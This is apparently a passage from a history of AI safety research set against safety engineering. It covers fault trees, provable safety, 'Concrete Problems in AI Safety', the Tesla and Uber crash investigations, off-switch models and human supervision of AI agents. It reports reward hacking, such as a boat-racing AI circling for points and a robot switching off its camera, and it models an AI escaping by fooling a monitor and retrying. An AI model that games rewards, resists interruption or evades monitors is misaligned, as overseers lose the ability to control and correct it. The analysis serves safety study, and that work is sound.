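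Safety standards reflect the same doubts. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard for airborne software gives no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability because their results are not yet trustworthy. A general standard for industrial safety systems recommends statistical testing even for the most critical software, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. MIRI's distrust of testing was therefore ordinary among engineers who certify aircraft software. This distrust could have brought MIRI closer to them, and it did lead Muehlhauser to their writings on verification, but it gave him no comparable reason to read about operators and organisations.

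Fault trees have a similar weakness. A company might keep an experimental AI behind two barriers: a monitor that misses a dangerous action 1 time in 1,000, and a sealed test environment that fails to contain it 1 time in 100. Both barriers have to fail before the AI does harm, so the analyst joins the failures with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities to get 1 in 100,000. But both barriers might run on one server, which breaks down 1 time in 10,000 and disables them together. An OR gate adds this second route to the accident, and the total rises to about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times the first estimate. Nearly all the risk comes from the server, so a better monitor would barely help.

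Safety engineers know this problem well and look for shared causes. An AI that is trying to escape creates two further difficulties. First, it can keep trying. If it makes 100,000 unnoticed attempts, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, its chance of escaping is about 63 per cent. Second, its ability is a shared cause, because an AI that can fool the monitor is also more likely to find a flaw in the test environment. If it breaks the second barrier half the time after passing the first, the risk of a single attempt is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the original figure. Ordinary tests will not reveal this if the AI behaves well during them.

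A proof has an advantage against an opponent because it covers every input within its model, including the one the opponent would choose. But a clever opponent will attack the assumptions instead, as Rivest did with Rabin's code.

### Members who worked with probabilities

The early AI safety community did not uniformly prefer proof. Two of the Oxford founders wrote about how to use small probabilities five years before the conversation with Karnofsky. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

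P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reader gives the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues thought this example rather optimistic. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

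Ord and colleagues divided the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a mistaken calculation. As evidence of mistaken calculations, they used real accidents and errors, such as NASA's loss of a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. They also used hospital studies in which about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses were wrong. They needed only an error rate, so they could use the data without a theory of what causes such errors.

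Their formula also applies to proofs. A proof of safety makes P(X | A) zero, which leaves P(X | not A) × P(not A). If a specification has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and a wrong one leads to disaster 1 time in 10, the risk is still 1 in 1,000. Relying on a proof therefore requires an estimate of how likely its assumptions are to fail. Ord and colleagues recommended adding a second, independent argument, because both would have to be flawed. This favours using proofs and tests together, provided they do not rest on the same mistaken assumption.

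The two founders of GCRI took a method directly from nuclear engineering. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which six conditions must hold together:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
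- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from doing harm.

In this tree, mathematical proof is one way to give an AI safe goals. The main alternative was to train the AI with rewards and punishments as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child. Either approach could fail because nobody attempted it, because the theory was wrong, because of a coding error or hardware fault, because an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. Barrett and Baum noted that a proof could give high confidence but not certainty, and that demanding one could delay an AI's launch. In a race between projects, some developers might see that delay as a reason to skip the proof.

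They assigned no probabilities, since many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In some places they did not know which gate to draw and wrote "AND/OR?". If two safety measures each fail independently 1 time in 10, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 with an AND gate, where both must fail, but 19 in 100 with an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

Barrett and Baum took the structure of their fault tree from the writings of Bostrom, Yampolskiy and others, without the real systems that were available for later risk assessments of deployed models. The tree still showed where people could intervene, for example by setting up boards to review risky research. It is also evidence that members of the community could use safety engineers' tools without a finished AI design.

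John Ridgway, a retired British safety engineer, doubted the numbers in fault trees for a different reason. He had worked on road traffic systems for 28 years, including safety analysis for the computers that control traffic on the M42 motorway. In one of MIRI's interviews with outside experts, he said his doubts began with project planning. A colleague wanted to estimate a likely duration for each task, along with lower and upper limits, instead of a single figure, and then run thousands of simulations. Ridgway objected that the limits were guesses too, so the simulations would make the results more precise without adding any knowledge.

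When he moved into safety engineering, he found the same thing in elaborate fault trees full of probabilities based on expert opinion. He distinguished random variation, such as the failure of physical parts, from ignorance. An expert's probability estimate for a new and complicated piece of software may be little more than a feeling.

Ridgway wanted engineers to use methods that represent ignorance openly and to learn how cognitive biases distort their judgement, not to prove everything. Bias was a favourite subject on Less Wrong, but Ridgway could hardly interest his own colleagues in it. His employer's training department was called the Best Practice Centre, which implied that anyone who disagreed with its courses was departing from best practice. He and MIRI had more in common with each other than either had with the average safety engineer he described.

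### Provably safe AI since 2023

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro revived the case for proof in their 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI". They relied on the fact that a small, simple program can check a proof, even though finding it might take a very capable AI, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. Computers could then block any program that came without a valid proof that it met the computer owner's requirements. They hoped that AI would also help to extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

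In a detailed reply on Less Wrong in 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that people can prove things about a model of the world, but not about the world itself. The most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough for a proof. Even a perfect model would need measurements of present conditions that nobody can make.

These objections are strong against any promise that an AI will do no harm in the world. They matter less for narrower claims, such as that a chip will not run a program without the right certificate, although people still have to check that the physical chip matches its design. The basic point would not have surprised MIRI in 2013 or the developers of seL4.

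Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme based on similar ideas. Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to place powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only within verified limits. ARIA hoped that showing this worked in industry would persuade governments to require it for powerful AI.

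ARIA changed the plan because AI improved faster than it had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She therefore wants to use AI to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

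The programme now resembles Rushby's work for NASA more than MIRI's agenda. Dalrymple's leading example is a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. In August 2026, ARIA merged Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader research area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. This reorganisation matters less than the earlier change of plan, because ARIA confirmed that the whole remit continues and that no current project lost funding.

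Ammann treats proof and probability as compatible. One kind of specification she describes sets an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. She also accepts that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Her solution includes tools that point out hidden assumptions and monitors that check whether the world still matches the model. A small team would use them to oversee many AI agents working far faster than people can, a job whose difficulties Bainbridge described in 1983.

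## The reference list of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave the AI safety community an alternative to MIRI's theorems. They described five problems that researchers could study by experimenting on existing kinds of AI, and called the harm they wanted to prevent "accidents". The paper's 170 references show whether people who preferred experiments to proofs drew on accident research any more than MIRI did.

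Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. They had close ties to the community's funders. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) called four of them friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, which he led.

They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system when its developers choose the wrong objective function, train it carelessly or make other errors in building it. An objective function is the numerical score that training pushes a system to raise. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates the five problems:

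- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because its objective rewards only fast cleaning.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward by seeing no mess switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot cannot ask the staff about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from occasional answers and cheaper clues.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot pokes a wet mop into an electrical socket.
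- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job in a factory uses factory chemicals in an office.

In the first two cases, the developers chose the wrong objective. In the third, they know the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. In the last two, the robot has the right objective but has not learned enough to pursue it safely.

### Where the paper came from

Steinhardt tried out some of these ideas a year earlier in an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) credits as an inspiration. He concluded that AI deserved as much care as other technologies, such as bridges, and tentatively that it would need more in the long term.

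Under the heading "Ordinary Engineering", Steinhardt complained that machine-learning models were opaque, fragile, poorly understood and hard to divide into separate parts. One program for picking out names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on one collection of documents and 58 per cent on another that looked similar. He thought machine learning had not yet reached even a typical level of safety.

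Under "Extraordinary Engineering", Steinhardt explained why AI might need more than ordinary engineering. A bridge has to do only a few things, such as stay up, so its designers can focus on a few properties, such as the strength of the steel. People will want AI to do many things, and nobody knows which few properties would make it safe. Its abilities might also grow too fast for trial and error. Steinhardt limited this part of the essay to risks that could affect a large fraction of humanity. An AI that harmed a few people would create a legal liability, he wrote, but perhaps should not motivate a major effort to take precautions. Most safety engineers work on these smaller accidents. None of the essay's 20 references is about bridges, or safety engineering in any other industry.

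Amodei came to the subject through speech recognition. He told Conn's podcast in August 2016 that his systems did almost as well as people on clear American speech but failed on other accents or with background noise. He then searched the machine-learning literature for earlier work on such failures and found a fair number of papers, but they were scattered, often old and tied to particular applications. He wanted a middle ground between these papers and what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about superintelligence, and a search in that area was unlikely to turn up studies of industrial accidents such as Three Mile Island.

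His interviewer was Baum, the co-founder of GCRI, who had recently helped draw a fault tree for advanced AI. Baum compared the cleaning robot to a genie and a mischievous child, and asked who would be liable for its mistakes. Neither he nor Amodei mentioned the fault tree or any other method from risk analysis. The podcast was a short introduction for a general audience, so the omission may mean little, but Baum was one of the few people in the community who could have made the connection.

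### Counting the references

| Field | References | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and other AI research | 86 | Image recognition, game playing, safe exploration |
| Writing on the risks and control of advanced AI | 29 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, papers from MIRI |
| Privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy | 23 | Discrimination by algorithms, attacks on AI systems, effects on jobs |
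| Statistics and economics | 16 | Causal inference, econometrics |
| Control theory, optimisation and verification | 13 | Aircraft collision avoidance, reachability analysis |
| Other | 3 | A recording of someone running their own code inside *Super Mario World* |

A few references could go in more than one row, since a paper on tuning a flying robot safely belongs to both machine learning and control theory. But none would fit in a row for accident research or human factors. Perrow, Reason, Leveson and Bainbridge are absent. So are Norman Rasmussen, who led the *Reactor Safety Study*, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how the operators of complex plants think and make mistakes.

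To deal with unfamiliar data, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" borrows a technique from econometrics and cites two papers, from 1949 and 1950, on estimating one equation without modelling the whole system it belongs to. Its six authors were evidently willing to read far outside their field for mathematics they could use in a learning algorithm. Perrow and Reason offer little mathematics of that kind, which may be why the paper does not cite them.

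One of the econometric references is "Networks and economic life", a chapter from a handbook of sociology. The paper cites it in support of a statistical method, probably by mistake. Anyone counting the references by field would wrongly credit sociology with an influence on the paper.

An idea can also reach a paper without a citation. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving a robot several reward functions, because it would be harder to cheat them all, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them together. Knight and Leveson's experiment had revealed such joint failures in software. A reference list can't show whether Amodei and colleagues knew of that experiment, learned its lesson second-hand or worked the point out for themselves.

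The reference list shows which literature "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed its readers to. This matters more than usual because the paper set the early technical agenda. A student who followed up every reference would have learned a good deal about reinforcement learning and nothing about why operators misread instruments.

### One paragraph on the older field

Near the end, Amodei and colleagues briefly described other communities that worked on AI safety. They gave one paragraph and three references to researchers on "cyber-physical systems", computers that control physical things. They praised an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the American system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and mentioned similar work on road traffic. They then moved on because this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".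 The next paragraph, with 11 references, covered MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which they said had also not focused much on modern machine learning.

Formal verification was out of reach for most neural networks in 2016, but hazard analysis, incident reporting and alarm design don't require proofs about the software. Amodei and colleagues apparently thought of the older field mainly as formal verification, which they found impractical. Neither they nor MIRI, which admired formal verification, took much interest in the rest of the field.

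"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made more use of reachability analysis, a method from control theory for working out from which states a system can still return to safety. It cited the same two papers on the method in four passages. Its example is a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four propellers, which may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time. If it falls at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate *a*, it needs a height of at least *v*²/2*a*. At 10 metres per second, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres. Below that height, it can no longer avoid hitting the ground.

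This is close to Leveson's idea of a hazard as a state that a system must never enter. Human factors is also clearly relevant. If a person has to notice the dive and take over, the aircraft keeps falling for the time *t* this takes, and the safe height becomes *v*²/2*a* + *vt*. A three-second delay raises it from 10 metres to 40. Human factors researchers measure such delays and study what makes them longer. Steinhardt had published on a related kind of verification with the roboticist Russ Tedrake, so he may have been the link to control theory, but there was no equivalent link to human factors.

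### Two explanations of the same accident

Suppose the robot from the factory spreads a harsh chemical on an office floor and somebody is hurt. Under the 2016 definition, the accident happened because the robot's training did not match its new surroundings. The remedies are to train it in many kinds of building and to train it to recognise an unfamiliar one and ask for help.

An analyst who follows Leveson would begin with the hazard, a harsh chemical on a surface that people touch, and ask who could have prevented it. The robot's goal did not rule out the chemical. The robot may have had no other cleaner, no sensor to identify what was in its tank and no way to detect that it had left the factory. The owner filled the tank, and the manufacturer sold the same machine for both places. Each of these facts suggests a remedy, and some are cheap.

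| Accident | Remedies in the objective or the training | Remedies in how people and equipment control the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chemical in an office | Train in varied buildings; detect unfamiliar surroundings | Chemical containers that do not fit office robots; a sensor in the tank |
| Wet mop in a socket | Practise in simulation; experiment only where mistakes do little harm | A safety switch that cuts the current; no experiments on customers' premises |
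| Camera switched off to avoid seeing mess | Combine several measures of cleanliness; set traps that reveal cheating | A camera that the robot cannot switch off; inspections by somebody who can withdraw the robot |

Amodei and colleagues could reply that a complete objective would include not hurting people with chemicals. But the same could be said of any harm a machine can do, and a developer who followed this reasoning would revise the objective even when a differently shaped container would solve the problem. Their definition also fits poorly when no part misbehaves. If the robot mops a corridor perfectly just as everyone leaves for the evening, somebody may slip, and the solution is to change the timetable. Kroll and colleagues point out that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended.

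The two explanations overlap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) recommended careful engineering, testing and human oversight, and said that its methods for limiting side effects would not replace attention to the ways each particular system might fail. It also recognized that a robot might act too often or too fast for anyone to check.

However, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats the people around its robot mainly as a scarce source of answers and hardly discusses the difficulties that Bainbridge described. Another of its assumptions, that a system which only makes recommendations can usually do relatively little harm, is also doubtful if people cannot check a machine that decides better than they do. Dobbe objects that the whole approach concentrates on the AI component and neglects how people use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) supports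 this criticism with real accidents.

### Written to recruit

The best defence of the paper is that it was meant for machine-learning researchers. When Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei why he had written it, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei said that many of his colleagues thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or worried that discussing it would feed that fear. Others doubted that anyone could usefully work on safety yet. He wanted to show them problems they could test, which fits Krueger's recollection that the community broadened the label "AI safety" to gain legitimacy.

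Each of the five problems comes with proposed experiments. In one, an agent has to move a block across a room full of vases, placed differently each time, and the researcher checks whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called it essential to ground concerns about AI in "real machine learning research". On the day of publication, OpenAI announced in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments.

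The approach worked. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI, told a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions. Within a year, Amodei and Christiano had worked with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a way to train an agent without writing down its objective. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, a second program learns to predict these choices, and the agent tries to earn a high predicted score. Amodei also had a demonstration of reward hacking, in which an AI steering a boat in a racing game found a lagoon full of targets and circled it endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. Some of his colleagues still told him that this was ordinary machine learning and that they could not see the connection to advanced AI.

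The need to persuade such people also shaped what counted as a good problem. Amodei and colleagues anticipated the objection that a bad objective is merely one designer's mistake and not a subject for research, so they looked for causes that recur in many systems and that a general algorithm might address. A hazard analysis deals with one system in one setting, so it can help an office owner decide what to change without giving a doctoral student a publishable result about robots in general.

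This explains the choice of problems better than it explains the gap in the references. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set aside space for neighbouring communities, and a sentence on Leveson would have been easy to add and would not have alarmed anyone. Probably none of the six authors thought of it. A demand for proof cannot explain the omission, since they had given up that demand.

### Hazards return

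Schulman and Steinhardt wrote the sequel, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), with Hendrycks and Carlini. It organizes a new list of problems around hazards. According to the paper, researchers should build AI systems that withstand hazards, identify hazards, steer the systems, and reduce the hazards of deploying them. The paper first called the last task "external safety", but a later version calls it "systemic safety".

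The 2021 list used the safety engineering term "hazard", but not in Leveson's sense. It treated hazards as events that a system can withstand, such as an attack or a freak event. Leveson's hazards are states of the system itself, so it makes little sense to speak of the system withstanding one. The list also still consisted of research topics for machine learning, although it covered more of a system's surroundings than the 2016 paper had.

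The next year Dan Hendrycks, its first author, went further in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to analysing existential risks from AI that he wrote with Mantas Mazeika. It starts with "time-tested concepts from hazard analysis and systems safety" before turning to systems that do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that earlier writing on existential risk lacked a grounded discussion of risk and had done only a rudimentary kind of hazard analysis. Hendrycks shared Bostrom's concern about those risks but drew the opposite conclusion about the value of experience with ordinary accidents, so the concern alone did not require anyone to ignore safety science.

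Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), has a chapter on safety engineering that covers Reason's Swiss cheese model, Perrow's normal accident theory and Leveson's systems approach. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on AI accidents published eight years earlier, cites none of this work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, cites the 2016 paper alongside works on aviation safety, medical error and the limits of normal accident theory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends layered defences and staged release as standard safety engineering.

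In 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote that it was increasingly popular to see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They regret the trend, because they want the field to include any research that aims to prevent harm from AI, whether or not it resembles engineering.

The 2016 idea of an accident is still in use. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines accidents as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", which would leave out the wet corridor. But the glossary also includes "abstraction error", the mistake of examining one component and drawing conclusions about the risk of the whole system and the organisation that runs it.

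## Accident investigations: the missing human operator

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared on 21 June 2016, about six weeks after the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died near Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) learned of the crash only when another agency opened an inquiry on 28 June, so its omission from the paper is understandable. Raji and Dobbe later used the crash to test the paper's vocabulary. They matched three of the paper's five problems with real failures that seemed to fit, and asked what the paper's descriptions missed.

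"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" classes two crashes under "safe exploration": the Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Both companies were improving their software with data from cars on public roads, where a learning system's mistakes can kill. The original 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", would direct attention to what the software did while learning, but the investigators also looked closely at the people in the driver's seats.

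### Williston: 25 seconds in 37 minutes

The Tesla hit a truck turning left across its path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered.

The driver had been travelling for 41 minutes, 37 of them with Autopilot controlling the speed and keeping the car in its lane. In those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour, almost two minutes before the crash.

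The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual said automatic steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps and for drivers who kept their hands on the wheel, but the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

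Raji and Dobbe point out that the car had what AI safety researchers call "safe interruptibility", since the driver could override it at any moment. He did not use the override. Raji and Dobbe describe him as bewildered and terrified, but the car's data show only that he did nothing, and he may never have seen the truck.

The NTSB concluded that checking for hands on the wheel was a poor test of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla had already tightened this check in September 2016, a year before the NTSB's report, by shortening the permitted hands-off periods and locking drivers out of automatic steering for up to an hour after three alerts. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another driver died in March 2019, when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a semitrailer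 at Delray Beach.

### Tempe: the footage that supervisors rarely watched

Uber paid operators to sit in its test cars and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 45 miles per hour when a woman began pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

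The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control.

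The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time.

Other protections were also missing. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, because the radars might interfere with each other. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

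Raji and Dobbe compare this case with "absent supervision", a problem from a set of simple test environments that DeepMind released in 2017. It tests whether an agent still avoids a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is there to punish it. In Tempe the supervisor was in the car, but nobody was checking her behaviour.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, not Uber's inadequate safety culture, as they also write. It listed poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to the safety culture. If the operator had been the only problem, Uber could have just replaced her, but the contributing causes called for changing the job itself. Uber did this by going back to two operators, limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installing a camera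 system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the primary cause of both crashes was people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, not the feature's technical function. They chose their cases by hand, so the cases cannot show how common such causes are. Their conclusion also understates Uber's technical mistakes. The NTSB criticised the design of the braking, and Uber later phased out the braking delay. A reader of the 2016 paper could have said something useful about software that did not account for jaywalkers, but probably less about the reduced crew or the unwatched footage.

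### Overreliance, vigilance and skill

The research behind these findings was almost 20 years old when the Tesla crashed. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of a system that could help, often because it has given false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Uber delayed braking to deal with false alarms, but the delay relied on the operator's attention, which automation tends to weaken.

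Disuse is not always a mistake. Another of Raji and Dobbe's cases is a system for recommending treatments, based on IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept its developers from accessing patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The system could not adapt when a new drug, approved after trials in only 55 patients, changed the treatment of lung cancer. No doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients, and this distrust may well have been justified.

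Overreliance also differs from the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described, in which the observer is still trying to watch. An overreliant observer has stopped trying because the machine is usually right. The half-hour limit on close watching cannot explain the Tempe crash, because it happened 19 minutes into the trip and the operator had been streaming video the whole time. By then Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and concluded that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to miss a failure.

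Improving a machine prevents fewer accidents than expected if its supervisor becomes less attentive as a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine makes a dangerous error once in 100 trips and its supervisor misses 20 per cent of these errors, which causes one accident in 500 trips. Engineers then reduce the errors to one in 1,000 trips, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 90 per cent of them. That causes one accident in about 1,100 trips, so a tenfold reduction in errors has only roughly halved the accidents.

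Both people knew how to brake, so neither crash is evidence for Bainbridge's point that supervisors lose their skill. Skill matters more in work such as controlling a chemical plant, where the person who takes over has to diagnose the fault and choose a response. Operators learn to do this by running the process themselves and seeing how it reacts, which someone who only supervises seldom does.

### How early AI safety papers modelled people

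In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied how to keep a machine from learning to resist interruption. They modeled the operator as a mathematical function that takes the history so far and returns a probability of interrupting the machine. They proved that one common learning method already had the property they wanted and showed how to modify another. The proof does not depend on whether the operator is paying attention.

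Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley treated the person as a holder of preferences in "The Off-Switch Game", also from 2016. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Only the person knows *U*, the action's value to them. If the robot acts, the expected value is E[*U*], and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets a perfectly rational person decide, they allow the action only when *U* is positive, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never lower than the other two values, so a robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason not to disable its off switch.

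Suppose the action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 4.5 on average, and waiting for a rational person to approve or block it is worth 9.5. If the person overlooks 60 per cent of the harmful cases, waiting is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 6.5, so supervision adds 2 instead of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered people who make random mistakes, but automation research suggests that the share of harmful cases a person overlooks varies with how rarely the robot errs, how it presents its proposals and what else the person has to do.

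"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained agents on people's choices between video clips, treating the person as a source of reward. It assumed that people chose at random 10 per cent of the time. A constant error rate is a reasonable approximation when people compare two short clips, but a bad one when they monitor a machine that rarely fails.

Researchers had good reasons for these simplifications. If the person is modelled as a fixed function, a researcher can calculate the machine's best strategy, or replace the person with a program and run an experiment thousands of times. If the person's behaviour changes with the machine's reliability, the researcher needs experiments on people before calculating anything. Assuming an ideal supervisor also lets researchers study whether the machine itself resists supervision, which matters because a machine that resists a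 perfect supervisor will not be safe with a distracted one.

The models left out whether anyone would press the switch in time. They also left out the employer, who decides how many people watch, for how long, and whether anyone checks on them. A preference for proof doesn't fully explain these omissions, because the researchers who trained agents on video clips ran experiments and still simplified people in much the same way.

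### Human factors and artificial general intelligence

Human factors researchers were slow to take up the AI safety community's subject. Salmon, an Australian professor who had worked on road, rail and aviation safety, was among the first. *Humanising non-human systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2019), presented at a conference in Canberra in November 2019, addressed the discipline's role in designing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) wrote that AGI could "either revolutionize or destroy humanity" and that hardly anyone had examined how human factors could influence it. They worked through a hypothetical AGI devised by Max Tegmark, a prominent member of the AI safety community, which had not yet borrowed much from human factors.

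*The risks associated with artificial general intelligence* (McLean et al., 2021), a systematic review of peer-reviewed articles on the subject, found only 16 that qualified. Some were philosophical discussions, some applied modelling techniques and some assessed existing rules and procedures. The count is low partly because a search of this kind leaves out blogs, books and institutes' own reports, where MIRI and its readers had done much of their writing.

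The group then applied its own methods to hypothetical machines. In one method, EAST Broken Links, analysts map who does which task and what information passes between them, then ask what would go wrong if each link broke. McLean, King and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, used it to study an AGI managing road traffic. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, combined it with a similar method to study an AGI-controlled combat aircraft. They found five kinds of risk, including misaligned goals, superintelligence and "enfeeblement" (people losing abilities they have handed over to machines).

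These studies resemble the hazard and operability reviews that ICI's engineers held before building a chemical plant. They support the view that researchers could have analyzed the hazards of an imagined AI all along. Their weakness is that the findings depend on the imagined design, and nobody can compare them with a real AGI.

In *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Salmon and colleagues (2023) saw little evidence that human factors was influencing AGI development. The field's late start on AGI gives some support to the explanation that safety scientists lacked interest, since AI safety researchers in 2005 would have found few human factors specialists offering to help. But they could still have read the decades of existing research on pilots and plant operators.

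### People who supervise AI agents

Many office workers who use AI agents now have the same job as the operator in Tempe. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks each with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and contained an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

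Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the study had results and missed the other 43. In 34 of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

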